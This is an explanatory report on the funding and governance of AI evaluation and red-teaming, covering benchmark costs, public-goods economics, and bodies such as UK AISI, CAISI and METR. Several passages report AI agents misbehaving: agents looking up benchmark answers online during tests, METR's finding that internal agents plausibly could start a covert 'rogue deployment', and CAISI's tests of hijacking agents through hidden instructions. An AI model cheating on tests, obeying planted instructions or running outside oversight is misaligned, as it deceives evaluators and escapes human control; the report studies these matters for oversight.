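# How shared AI evaluation and red-teaming can be funded and governed

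## What does shared AI testing consist of, what does it cost and who pays now?

In shared AI testing, several parties use the same resources to find out what AI models can do and what harm they could cause. The parties include developers, governments, university researchers and companies deciding which model to buy. The resources, together called shared evaluation infrastructure, are test questions, the software for running them, computing power, expert staff and agreements that let outsiders use a model. An evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or safeguards.

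*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as measurement infrastructure with several kinds of user. Developers use it to assess themselves, customers to choose products, funders to decide where to put money, and regulators to decide when to step in. Customers and regulators cannot observe a model's abilities directly, so they depend on published scores, technical reports and news of accidents.

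Few outside organisations test the most advanced ("frontier") models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialised private evaluators, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as government examples. Only a few developers take part, and they do so voluntarily.

### The parts of a test

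A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Its tasks, or items, may be exam questions, faulty programs to repair or a simulated computer network to break into. Writing realistic items takes a lot of work. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described how the institute first adapted public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a system and retrieves a hidden string of text. Those puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and they seldom included defenders watching for intruders. AISI's staff then built their own networks, with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software.

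The harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools, and records and scores its answers. It matters most for AI agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built a common harness for agents and used it to run a public leaderboard. Setting up a single benchmark had previously taken one person up to a week, and running the tasks one after another could take weeks more. The common harness ran the tasks in parallel on hundreds of rented machines and finished in hours. It still needed upkeep, because a change to OpenAI's interface broke several of the agent programs and some hosting companies replaced a model with another version under the same name without notice.

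Computing power is the part of testing with a visible price. Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. An evaluator's bill therefore depends heavily on which models it tests, and the most capable models tend to be the most expensive.

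Experts write the test items, check that each has a defensible answer, and sometimes take the test themselves so that readers can compare a model's score with a human one. Experts made 71 attempts to provide the human comparison for RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

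Testing also requires access to the model. Anyone can pay to test a released model through its ordinary interface, but testing an unreleased one, or a version without its safety filters, requires the developer's consent. Most outside evaluations so far have not reached developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company's internal safeguards are adequate. Providing access also takes work by the developer. A 2024 forum post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its work with METR needed "significant science and engineering support on our end". The post accepts that deep access might be laborious but questions why sharing the ordinary programming interface would be. Early access also raises the risk that product details leak.

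A test is of little use to others unless the evaluator reports how they ran it. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that such a report cover six things: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, its method, the resources and access available, how the evaluators protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The auditor's identity and resources are directly relevant to funding. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored low because it is weak or because too little was spent on the test.

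### How a benchmark differs from red-teaming

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its faults can be fixed. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and produces comparable scores, while a red team changes its approach as it learns and produces a list of faults in one system at one time. The two are easy to confuse in cybersecurity, where a capture-the-flag benchmark measures how well a model can attack a computer, but a red team usually attacks the model itself.

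Benchmarks and expert red-teaming incur costs at different times. Much of the cost of a benchmark comes before anyone runs it, and the finished items can then be used to test many models. Red-teaming requires experts' time for every new system. A team can reuse its attack methods and turn the faults it finds into test items, but it still has to make fresh attempts when a model changes.

OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly separates "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies in biology and assessments by outside evaluators. The deep dives check the results of the scalable tests, and an internal safety group can request them. OpenAI undertook to involve third parties in deeper testing "when available and feasible". So cheap tests screen every model, and the company's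 own staff decide when the expensive work is warranted.

Public figures on the price of a red-teaming exercise are scarce. Benchmarks have left a much better trail of costs.

### What it costs to build a test and to run it

Building a test is a fixed cost, which the builder pays once no matter how many models take the test. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that design neural networks automatically, is an extreme case. Its builders used more than 100 years of processor time on Google's AI chips to train candidate networks and store the results in a table. Researchers could then look up results instead of running comparisons that would each have taken between one and more than a hundred processor-hours. Most builders do not publish a figure for the labour of writing and checking test items, so the fixed cost is the least documented part of the total cost.

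Running costs are better known, thanks largely to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs, each one agent's attempt at one task, cost about $40,000 in computing, or roughly $1.84 a run.

Costs varied widely around the average. A full run of ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while a full run of Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, averaged over $450. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, and tested a cheaper Anthropic model instead. Costs also depended heavily on the scaffold, the program that supplies a model's prompts, tools and control logic. On Online Mind2Web, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, but their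 accuracy differed by two percentage points.

The $40,000 excludes wages. The paper has about thirty authors, who wrote the system for managing the rented machines from scratch. The figure also reflects September 2025 prices for models that developers have since superseded. Such prices can change a lot, and by that month OpenAI's o3 model cost 80% less than at its release.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives comparable figures for a wider range of tests. The figures below are for one complete evaluation of one model or agent, and the ranges reflect the choice of model and scaffold.

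| Benchmark | One complete evaluation | Cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | 0.19 to 77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software faults to repair | 4 to 1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | 7.80 to 2,829 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, one attempt each | about 5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replication of 20 research papers | about 9,500 |

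Most of these prices cover one attempt at each task, but agents' results vary between attempts. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent that succeeded 60% of the time on a single attempt could fall to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. Running every part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Testing can be done with less computing, but the savings shrink as tests come closer to real work. For older benchmarks made up of separate questions, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order, because a small subset of the questions is enough to show most of the difference between models. The best comparable result for agents is a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each agent task is a long sequence of actions and dropping a few tasks doesn't shorten the rest.

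Sharing results would also save money. A developer may pay for an evaluation, a university group may then repeat part of it, and an auditor may pay a third time, because each publishes only a final score and not the detailed records. The Hugging Face article makes this argument in promoting a common format for such records, but it doesn't count how often the duplication happens. The argument is still plausible, and it gives an economic reason to share test results as well as tests. Kapoor and colleagues shared the full logs of their runs.

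### Why a cheap test can mislead

An evaluator with little money can test fewer models, repeat each task less often or stop each attempt sooner. Stopping sooner can make a model look less capable than it is. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* warned of this effect in tests with low computing budgets, and MLex covered the warning in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

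AISI gave agents a token budget for each task and measured how success changed as the budget grew. It expressed the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models in its cyber tests, the estimated horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who could afford only the smaller budget would have reported that these models were much less dangerous. The trend in time horizons across the preceding year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

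AI agents need more computing for longer tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and in cybersecurity those are often the ones that matter most for assessing risk. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

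Ordinary evaluations fall far short of such budgets. In the technical paper behind the briefing, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts at each task and between 5 million and 100 million tokens an attempt. Published evaluations of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, typically allow about 64,000 tokens, and those of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, about 1 million. Scores on both benchmarks kept rising past those limits.

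More computing does not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Kapoor and colleagues found that raising a model's reasoning effort, a setting that makes it think for longer, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Extra budget seems to help where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. The cyber tests suited it particularly well because the agent could find out whether it had succeeded and continue if it had not. The warning is therefore strongest for cybersecurity, and an evaluator should not assume that 20 times the budget would change a medical score.

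A single test attempt is also fairly cheap. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, the average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At $10 each, five attempts at each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in AISI's suite would cost about $3,550 for one model. The total grows with the number of models, tasks and attempts. Higher success rates also become increasingly expensive to reach. Success in that study rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain of the same size cost twice as much as the last. A government institute can afford this, but a university group that wants to check the institute's result on a dozen models may not be able to.

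### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

The fixed cost of a test is hard to recover because many people can use the test once it exists. Economists call something a public good when one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can keep non-payers out. A benchmark score on a public website is close to a public good, because a thousand buyers can consult it as easily as one. A club good, such as a leaderboard behind a subscription, also serves many users at once, but its owner can shut out those who do not pay. Free-riding is using something while leaving others to pay for it.

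Suppose, as an invented example, that a test suite costs $2 million to build and that twenty organisations would each gain $300,000 from having it. The combined gain is $6 million, three times the cost, but no organisation will build the suite alone because it would spend $2 million to gain $300,000. If all twenty shared the cost equally, each would pay $100,000 and come out $200,000 ahead. But if the finished suite is open to everyone, each organisation does better still by letting the other nineteen pay. Seven contributors could cover the cost and each still gain a little, so every organisation can hope to be among the thirteen that pay nothing. If too many of them wait for others to pay, the suite won't be built.

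Allowing only payers to use the suite can solve this, because an organisation then has to choose between a gain of $200,000 and nothing, and it will pay. But a small research group for which the suite is worth $20,000 stays outside, although letting it in would have cost the others almost nothing. Taxes and charitable grants avoid this exclusion by covering the fixed cost directly, but it then matters who provides the money and how long it lasts.

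*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models the argument formally. Let V be the value to society of a valid benchmark and C the cost of investing in it. A planner acting for everyone would invest until another dollar of cost added only a dollar of value. A private builder collects only a fraction α of V, where α lies between 0 and 1, so it weighs αV against C and stops sooner. In the invented example, α is one twentieth for any single user, which is too little to justify building anything. The proof is sound for the situation it describes, but it doesn't establish the size of the shortfall. A developer that gains publicity from its benchmark, or a firm that sells tests to many clients, has a higher α and will invest closer to the amount the planner would choose.

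### Why test items wear out

Test items don't fit well into the textbook categories of economic goods. Like a public good, an item is free to read and remains intact for the next reader, but each exposure can make it a less useful measure. If the question or its answer enters a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may score well by recalling the answer. Kapoor and colleagues also found eight cases in which agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online during the test.

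Esposito and Zhang express the wear as a formula. The discriminating power of an item, meaning its ability to tell strong models from weak ones, is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the item and c is the ability of the best current models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model or no model answers correctly cannot distinguish between them. The last term, z, runs from 0 for an item that developers and models have never seen to 1 for one that has become entirely predictable. An item with θ equal to c and z at 0.5 has lost half its power. The power of the whole benchmark is the weighted sum over its items, so it declines as models improve and as items become known. Keeping items secret slows only the second kind of decline. Models passed the human standard on SuperGLUE, an older language test, within eighteen months of its introduction.

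Besides building and running a test, its owner must therefore pay to replace items as they wear out. Esposito and Zhang argue that this cost rises ever more steeply as models improve, because new items must be near the limit of what the best models can do, and few people can write questions at that level. They assume this steepening rather than derive it, and support it with pay data from micro1, a platform for expert work, which show higher pay for this kind of judgement. The assumption seems reasonable for mathematics or biology, but less obviously so for tasks that are hard because they are long, since engineers can extend these by, for example, adding machines and steps to a simulated network.

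Sharing uses up some parts of testing more than others. A test harness loses nothing when its code is published, and outside users may find its bugs, so it can be a public good. So can a public report, provided it does not reveal the test items. Computing power and expert hours are private goods, because an hour spent on one model is not available for another. The owner of test items has to restrict access to keep them useful, which shuts out some people who would like to check the results. A single method of payment is unlikely to suit all of these.

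### Who pays now

Most evaluators have several sources of funding. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard was funded by two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, and two bodies at Princeton University. OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, supplied free credits for using them. AISI is part of the British government. The research organisation Epoch AI charges partners at least as much as industry consultants do and, according to its *Support us*, uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research. Some grants for shared tools are very small by industry standards. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, reports giving $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of 400 members, for a public dashboard of results. The coalition's data format, which CAISI has adopted, makes results from different evaluators comparable.

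*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the broadest attempt to trace this money. It covers 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish on their models' capabilities and safety. The study lists every evaluation the cards cited, identifies who carried it out, and traces each evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, developers did 68%, or about 353, internally, and others did the remaining 166 or so.

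The outside share comes from a few organisations that recur in different developers' cards. Some of them receive money from the developers they help to evaluate, a conflict of interest with a long history in auditing. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders also recurs among their backers. The researchers found this funding significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. Two evaluators that look independent of each other may therefore depend on the same funder, and losing one large funder could weaken several evaluators at once.

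The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of money or effort, so a benchmark that takes an afternoon can count as much as a red-teaming exercise that takes a month. The figure also relies on documents that developers write. Developers may run many internal tests that they never publish, which would make the true internal share higher, but outsiders also publish many evaluations that no system card cites, which would make it lower. Another ICML paper, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 evaluation sources from third parties, on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. It found the developers' own reporting sparse and often superficial, which suggests that a count based on their documents can miss a lot.

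Funders and evaluators also disclose only what they choose to, so the map is best read as a record of disclosed funding relationships. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that some developers already share details of their evaluations privately with selected bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. The public sees only part of that exchange. The finding that outside testing depends on few funders is probably more reliable than the exact percentage, though undisclosed funding could change that finding too.

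## What can taxpayers and donors finance, and how dependable is their money?

Taxpayers and donors can fund tests of AI models so that the tester doesn't have to sell its services to the company that built the model. A tax-funded institute or a charity loses no customer when it publishes a bad result, and it can give away tools that a commercial tester would have to sell. The main public examples are AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, and the main donor-funded one is METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents.

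Publicly funded and donor-funded evaluators have very uneven resources. AISI's ordinary annual budget is nearly nine times the $10 million that Congress set aside for CAISI in 2026, and METR raised commitments in six months worth about seven times that amount. All three need a developer's permission to test a model before its release, which funding alone does not secure.

### Why have governments do the testing?

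Besides avoiding free-riding through taxation, governments can use legal powers and secret information, which private evaluators mostly cannot.

A law can require a developer to give testers access to its model. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Britain and the United States rely on voluntary cooperation instead. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, but it left developers free to decline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Neither government so far uses the advantage that legal compulsion could give it.

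A test of whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon may draw on classified information. CAISI chairs a taskforce on AI and national security whose members include the National Security Agency and the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security. AISI's interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A private evaluator can hire former officials, but it cannot authorise its staff to read classified material.

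Public bodies can also release their tools for free. CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent working in this environment, for instance by hiding instructions in the material the agent reads. CAISI published its first results in January 2025 and released the improved code.

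### What the UK institute spends, shares and keeps back

AISI sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has £66 million (about $88 million at the October 2026 exchange rate) to spend each financial year, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. It employs more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. It also has priority access to national computing programmes, so its resources exceed its cash budget. Those programmes are worth more than £1.5 billion in total, a figure that covers more than AISI's share.

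In October, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million to test new AI systems and develop technical standards, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Chancellor repeated the promise in the Budget the following week, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Treasury did not state how many years the money has to cover, although it did for other parts of the package, such as the £23 million over three years for a new AI Economics Institute. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, also gives only the total for AISI in its summary, *Budget Bytes* (2026).

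AISI's annual budget depends heavily on how many years the new money covers. If the £66 million continues and the new money comes on top of it, AISI would have £186 million for a single year, £106 million a year over three years, or £96 million a year over four. Its budget could therefore nearly triple or grow by less than half. Even before the increase, AISI was the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates frontier models, as Reid reported in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026).

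The AI Security Institute (AISI) shares tools and findings and funds outside researchers. It publishes Inspect, its software for running tests, and dozens of ready-made evaluations. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of AISI's own testing. It has also published accounts of the pre-release tests it ran with its American counterpart on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers, and in one round it offered up to £200,000 per project.

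AISI keeps other work private. It describes "many", but not all, of its evaluation tools as open. Companies also give it what it calls privileged access to their development methods, which it would probably lose if it published what it learned. Keeping some test items private also protects them from contamination. An outside researcher can run AISI's software on a released model but cannot repeat everything AISI did with an unreleased one.

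### What CAISI does and what Congress gives it

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the US Commerce Department. According to a March briefing (NIST, 2026), CAISI tests models' general ability in mathematics, reasoning and software engineering, and their potential for misuse in cyber, chemical and biological attacks. It also quickly evaluates new Chinese models and measures how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent.

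CAISI obtains much of what it needs through agreements. Three frontier developers give it access to models before and after release, and they waive the terms of service that would forbid it from attacking their safeguards. CAISI shares its results with them in confidence so that they can improve those safeguards. METR, the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and others have signed a different type of agreement, which can give CAISI access to private benchmarks and let it share improved versions. More than 290 organisations take part through a consortium. These arrangements can help a small centre do more than its budget alone would allow, but it depends on the goodwill of many partners.

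American officials and legislators have proposed several different budgets for CAISI, and only one of the sums below has become law.

| Amount | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | CAISI's part of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026 | Congress approved it in January 2026 |
| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | Request to Congress |
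| $20 million a year | A bill to establish CAISI in law | A House committee approved it in June 2026 |
| $100 million a year | An amendment to that bill | Its sponsor withdrew it |

The 2026 appropriations wording, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, sets a maximum for CAISI's funding and a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole. CAISI received the full $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

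*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. It does not explain why the starting figure is $1 million above the 2026 ceiling, but the request is more than two and a half times either number. But the same budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House of Representatives' draft budget gives the laboratories slightly less, $725.4 million.

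Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would establish CAISI in law. In the American system, such a bill authorises a programme and a level of spending, but Congress must provide the money separately. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill on 25 June. Obernolte believes that CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year. He proposed that figure as an amendment but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount.

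Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), the bill that covers NIST, was still a draft for the committee's own use on 12 November, and the $28 million was still only a request.

### Other public programmes

NIST also runs *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme that tackles contamination by keeping test data hidden from developers. An organisation with a practical problem contributes the data, and NIST holds it in a closed environment. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them all on the same data, scores them with the same measures and posts the results on a public website.

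In return for taking part, the organisation that supplied the data learns how leading models perform on its own problem without having to arrange an evaluation, and a developer learns how its model compares with others on data that none of them has trained on. NIST treats the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", an official category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

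NIST planned to start AITE testing in the summer of 2026 with only three subjects: genomic data, events in video recordings, and quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures used in quantum computing research. In the first of four phases, NIST accepts very few additional tests and models while it works out its procedures. It plans to take large numbers of both from the third phase. NIST warns that results on so few datasets do not predict performance on other tasks, and it does not endorse the products it tests.

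A voluntary programme can produce a misleading public record even when the test data stays hidden. Developers who expect a poor score can stay away, so the ranking may make the field look better than it is. A developer that could submit many versions of a model and compare their scores could also gradually tune it to the hidden data.

The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, also pays METR to advise it on methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR describes the contract as a small part of its income and gives no amount. The contract does not show how much the Office spends on evaluation as a whole.

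### METR's money and its rule on payment

METR started as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, and became independent in 2023. A year later it received its first large grant through the Audacious Project, a fundraising initiative based at TED, the conference organisation. The initiative committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND for a joint project called Canary (RAND, 2024). The partners planned to build tests for dangerous capabilities, run them on each new generation of frontier models, and share their tools so that newer evaluators could start more cheaply. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

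In August 2026 METR reported around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, in a notice listed on its *Updates* page. CNBC (2026) compared this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR declared to the US tax authority for 2024. The new sum is more than five times as large, but donors may pay a commitment over several years. For example, METR's $17 million share of the Audacious grant was larger than all the contributions it declared for 2024, the year the grant was announced, so not all of it can have been counted in that year. Donors have promised METR far more than before, but its annual income may have risen much less than the comparison implies.

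The commitments are also large compared with METR's earlier plans. METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. At $15 million a year, $71 million would last nearly five years. METR has since taken on more work, including investigations of incidents involving AI agents, so it will presumably spend faster than that.

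METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Featured Research* page adds that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments of frontier systems. METR's *Why donate?* says it also declines donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR used to be less strict. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

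METR does accept free use of the companies' models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, and METR also names xAI as a supplier. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement that also lists computing credits. METR uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, and calls them "significant" but does not say what they are worth. Barnes listed the free tokens among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several companies provide free access for research even when METR is not evaluating one of their models.

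METR takes no cash from developers, but they cover part of its costs. If they stopped, METR could use donations to buy tokens for models already on the market, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused.

Donations have paid for work that few customers would have commissioned. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how those companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The four companies would have had little reason to pay for that conclusion. METR's own *Progress Report* (2026) describes the study as the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind.

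### Annual budgets and political priorities

Politics affects when public funding arrives. Congress passed NIST's 2026 budget in mid-January, three and a half months into the fiscal year and after a record-breaking government shutdown. An evaluator that learns its budget that late will struggle to hire experts for a year of writing test items. AISI reports long-term funding commitments, which put it in a better position, though a later government could revise them.

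Congress has also protected science agencies from deeper cuts. The president had proposed reducing their 2026 budgets by between 24% and 57%, but Congress instead raised NIST's total to about $1.85 billion, with a House vote of 397 to 28. But Gates and Szakal's figures show that about $663 million of that total went to projects chosen by individual members of Congress, while funding for NIST's laboratories fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. CAISI's funding has been steady at $10 million, which protects existing work but leaves little for the rising cost of testing more capable agents. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to increase CAISI's funding.

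A government can also change a testing body's purpose. CAISI used to be the US AI Safety Institute. By March 2026 its stated aims included spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. The 2027 budget request justifies the increase partly by citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An organisation with that purpose has a reason to judge American models leniently and Chinese ones harshly. The administration's AI plan also recommends that NIST test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risk.

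Defenders of CAISI can point out that it has continued to test for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and that the larger budget would expand this work. It also tests American and Chinese models against the same kind of hijacking attack and has released some of its code, so outsiders can check part of its work. An elected government may also legitimately decide which risks deserve public money. Politics most visibly affects what CAISI chooses to test. It is harder to judge whether politics also affects the results, because CAISI shares many of them only with developers or national security agencies.

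AISI also changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", but its research still covers AI alignment and the influence of AI on people's views. A testing programme that depends on one government can stop covering a subject when that government loses interest in it. Funding from several governments, or from both public and private sources, reduces that risk.

### Can public bodies and charities hire the people they need?

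Experts who can test frontier models can usually earn more by building them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that this makes it hard for CAISI to recruit. He proposed that specialists come to government for temporary "tours of duty". This would bring in up-to-date knowledge, but an official who expects to return to a developer may hesitate to offend a future employer.

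AISI's growth to more than 100 technical staff shows that a public body can recruit in this market. Many of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer previously led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience helps AISI find weaknesses, but it also means the testers come from the same small profession as the people whose models they test.

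Higher pay does not fully solve the hiring problem. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies, but Barnes said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers after its large fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. It had earlier said that fundraising limited its recruiting, but the main shortage now seems to be of people. If public budgets rose suddenly, evaluators could face the same shortage and might simply outbid one another for the same specialists.

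### Access that a developer can refuse

Most of METR's risk assessments have depended on developers' consent. METR lists 22 assessments and labels 19 of them as partnerships with a developer. The other three, all from 2025, covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, which anyone can download and run.

Government bodies have the same difficulty. CAISI's early access depends on its agreements with developers. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). That wording suggests AISI had to do some negotiating before it could begin.

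A developer could therefore punish an unwelcome finding by refusing access, without withdrawing any money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence depends partly on whether an evaluator suffers consequences for an unfavourable report. METR's experience so far is reassuring. After publishing the Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, it still tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both before release. METR has some protection because refusing a well-known evaluator would bring bad publicity. A smaller evaluator has less protection, and a developer under commercial pressure might accept the publicity. Legislation could make access dependable for public bodies, and for private evaluators if the law named or licensed them.

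### A small circle of donors

Some critics think METR's donors are too much alike. *Quién está detrás de METR* (Infobae, 2026) reports that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk, and that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Donors who already believe AI is very dangerous might welcome alarming results and lose interest in reassuring ones. They might also pay for tests of whether people could lose control of AI but neglect tests for bias or privacy problems, which affect people now.

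METR's supporters are more varied than this criticism implies. They include the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. The Audacious Project combines money from many philanthropists, including the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. METR has also published findings that do not fit the view that AI is unstoppable, including a randomised trial in which experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools improved their productivity.

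But METR's list gives no amounts, so one donor out of twenty could be supplying half the money. Evidence that a few funders support many evaluators makes this a practical concern. Schmidt Sciences, for example, supports both METR and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. METR also receives public money through AISI, so a cut at AISI could weaken METR too. Publishing each large donor's share would show how exposed METR is and answer some of the criticism of its independence.

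The objection that donors choose which risks get studied is harder to answer. Donors are free to spend their money on the risks they care about, and voters cannot remove them. Public funders can pay for some of the work that donors neglect, although their priorities change with each government.

### Company money inside public programmes

A publicly run programme can still take developers' money. AISI runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI gave it about £5.6 million (Capacity, *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*, 2026), roughly a fifth of the total of just over £27 million. The money supports 60 projects in eight countries. Microsoft also contributed, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services belong to the coalition behind the project. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, warned against depending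 too much on foreign technology companies, though he has a commercial interest in the argument because Civo competes with some of them.

OpenAI's contribution funds outside research, not AISI's tests of OpenAI's models. It equals about 8% of AISI's ordinary annual budget, and AISI could continue testing without it. AISI still has a conflict of interest, because it accepts money for one of its main programmes from a company whose models it evaluates. A separate public body could run the grants, so that AISI would have no reason to worry about a donor's reaction to its tests.

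The planned AI Biosecurity Lab involves a much larger contribution, with £100 million from the government and an offer from OpenAI and Anthropic of up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from AISI and is meant to detect biological threats, so the credits do not fund evaluations of the companies' own products. They could still make the government reliant on two suppliers that AISI, another part of government, is supposed to test. The credits may also cost the companies much less than £200 million, because they set the prices of their own models.

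## What happens when members or subscribers pay for access?

Users of a test, such as a developer that wants to improve its model or a bank choosing which model to buy, will often pay for reliable results. This income does not depend on a legislature or a donor, but the seller has to keep something from people who do not pay, which makes the test a club good.

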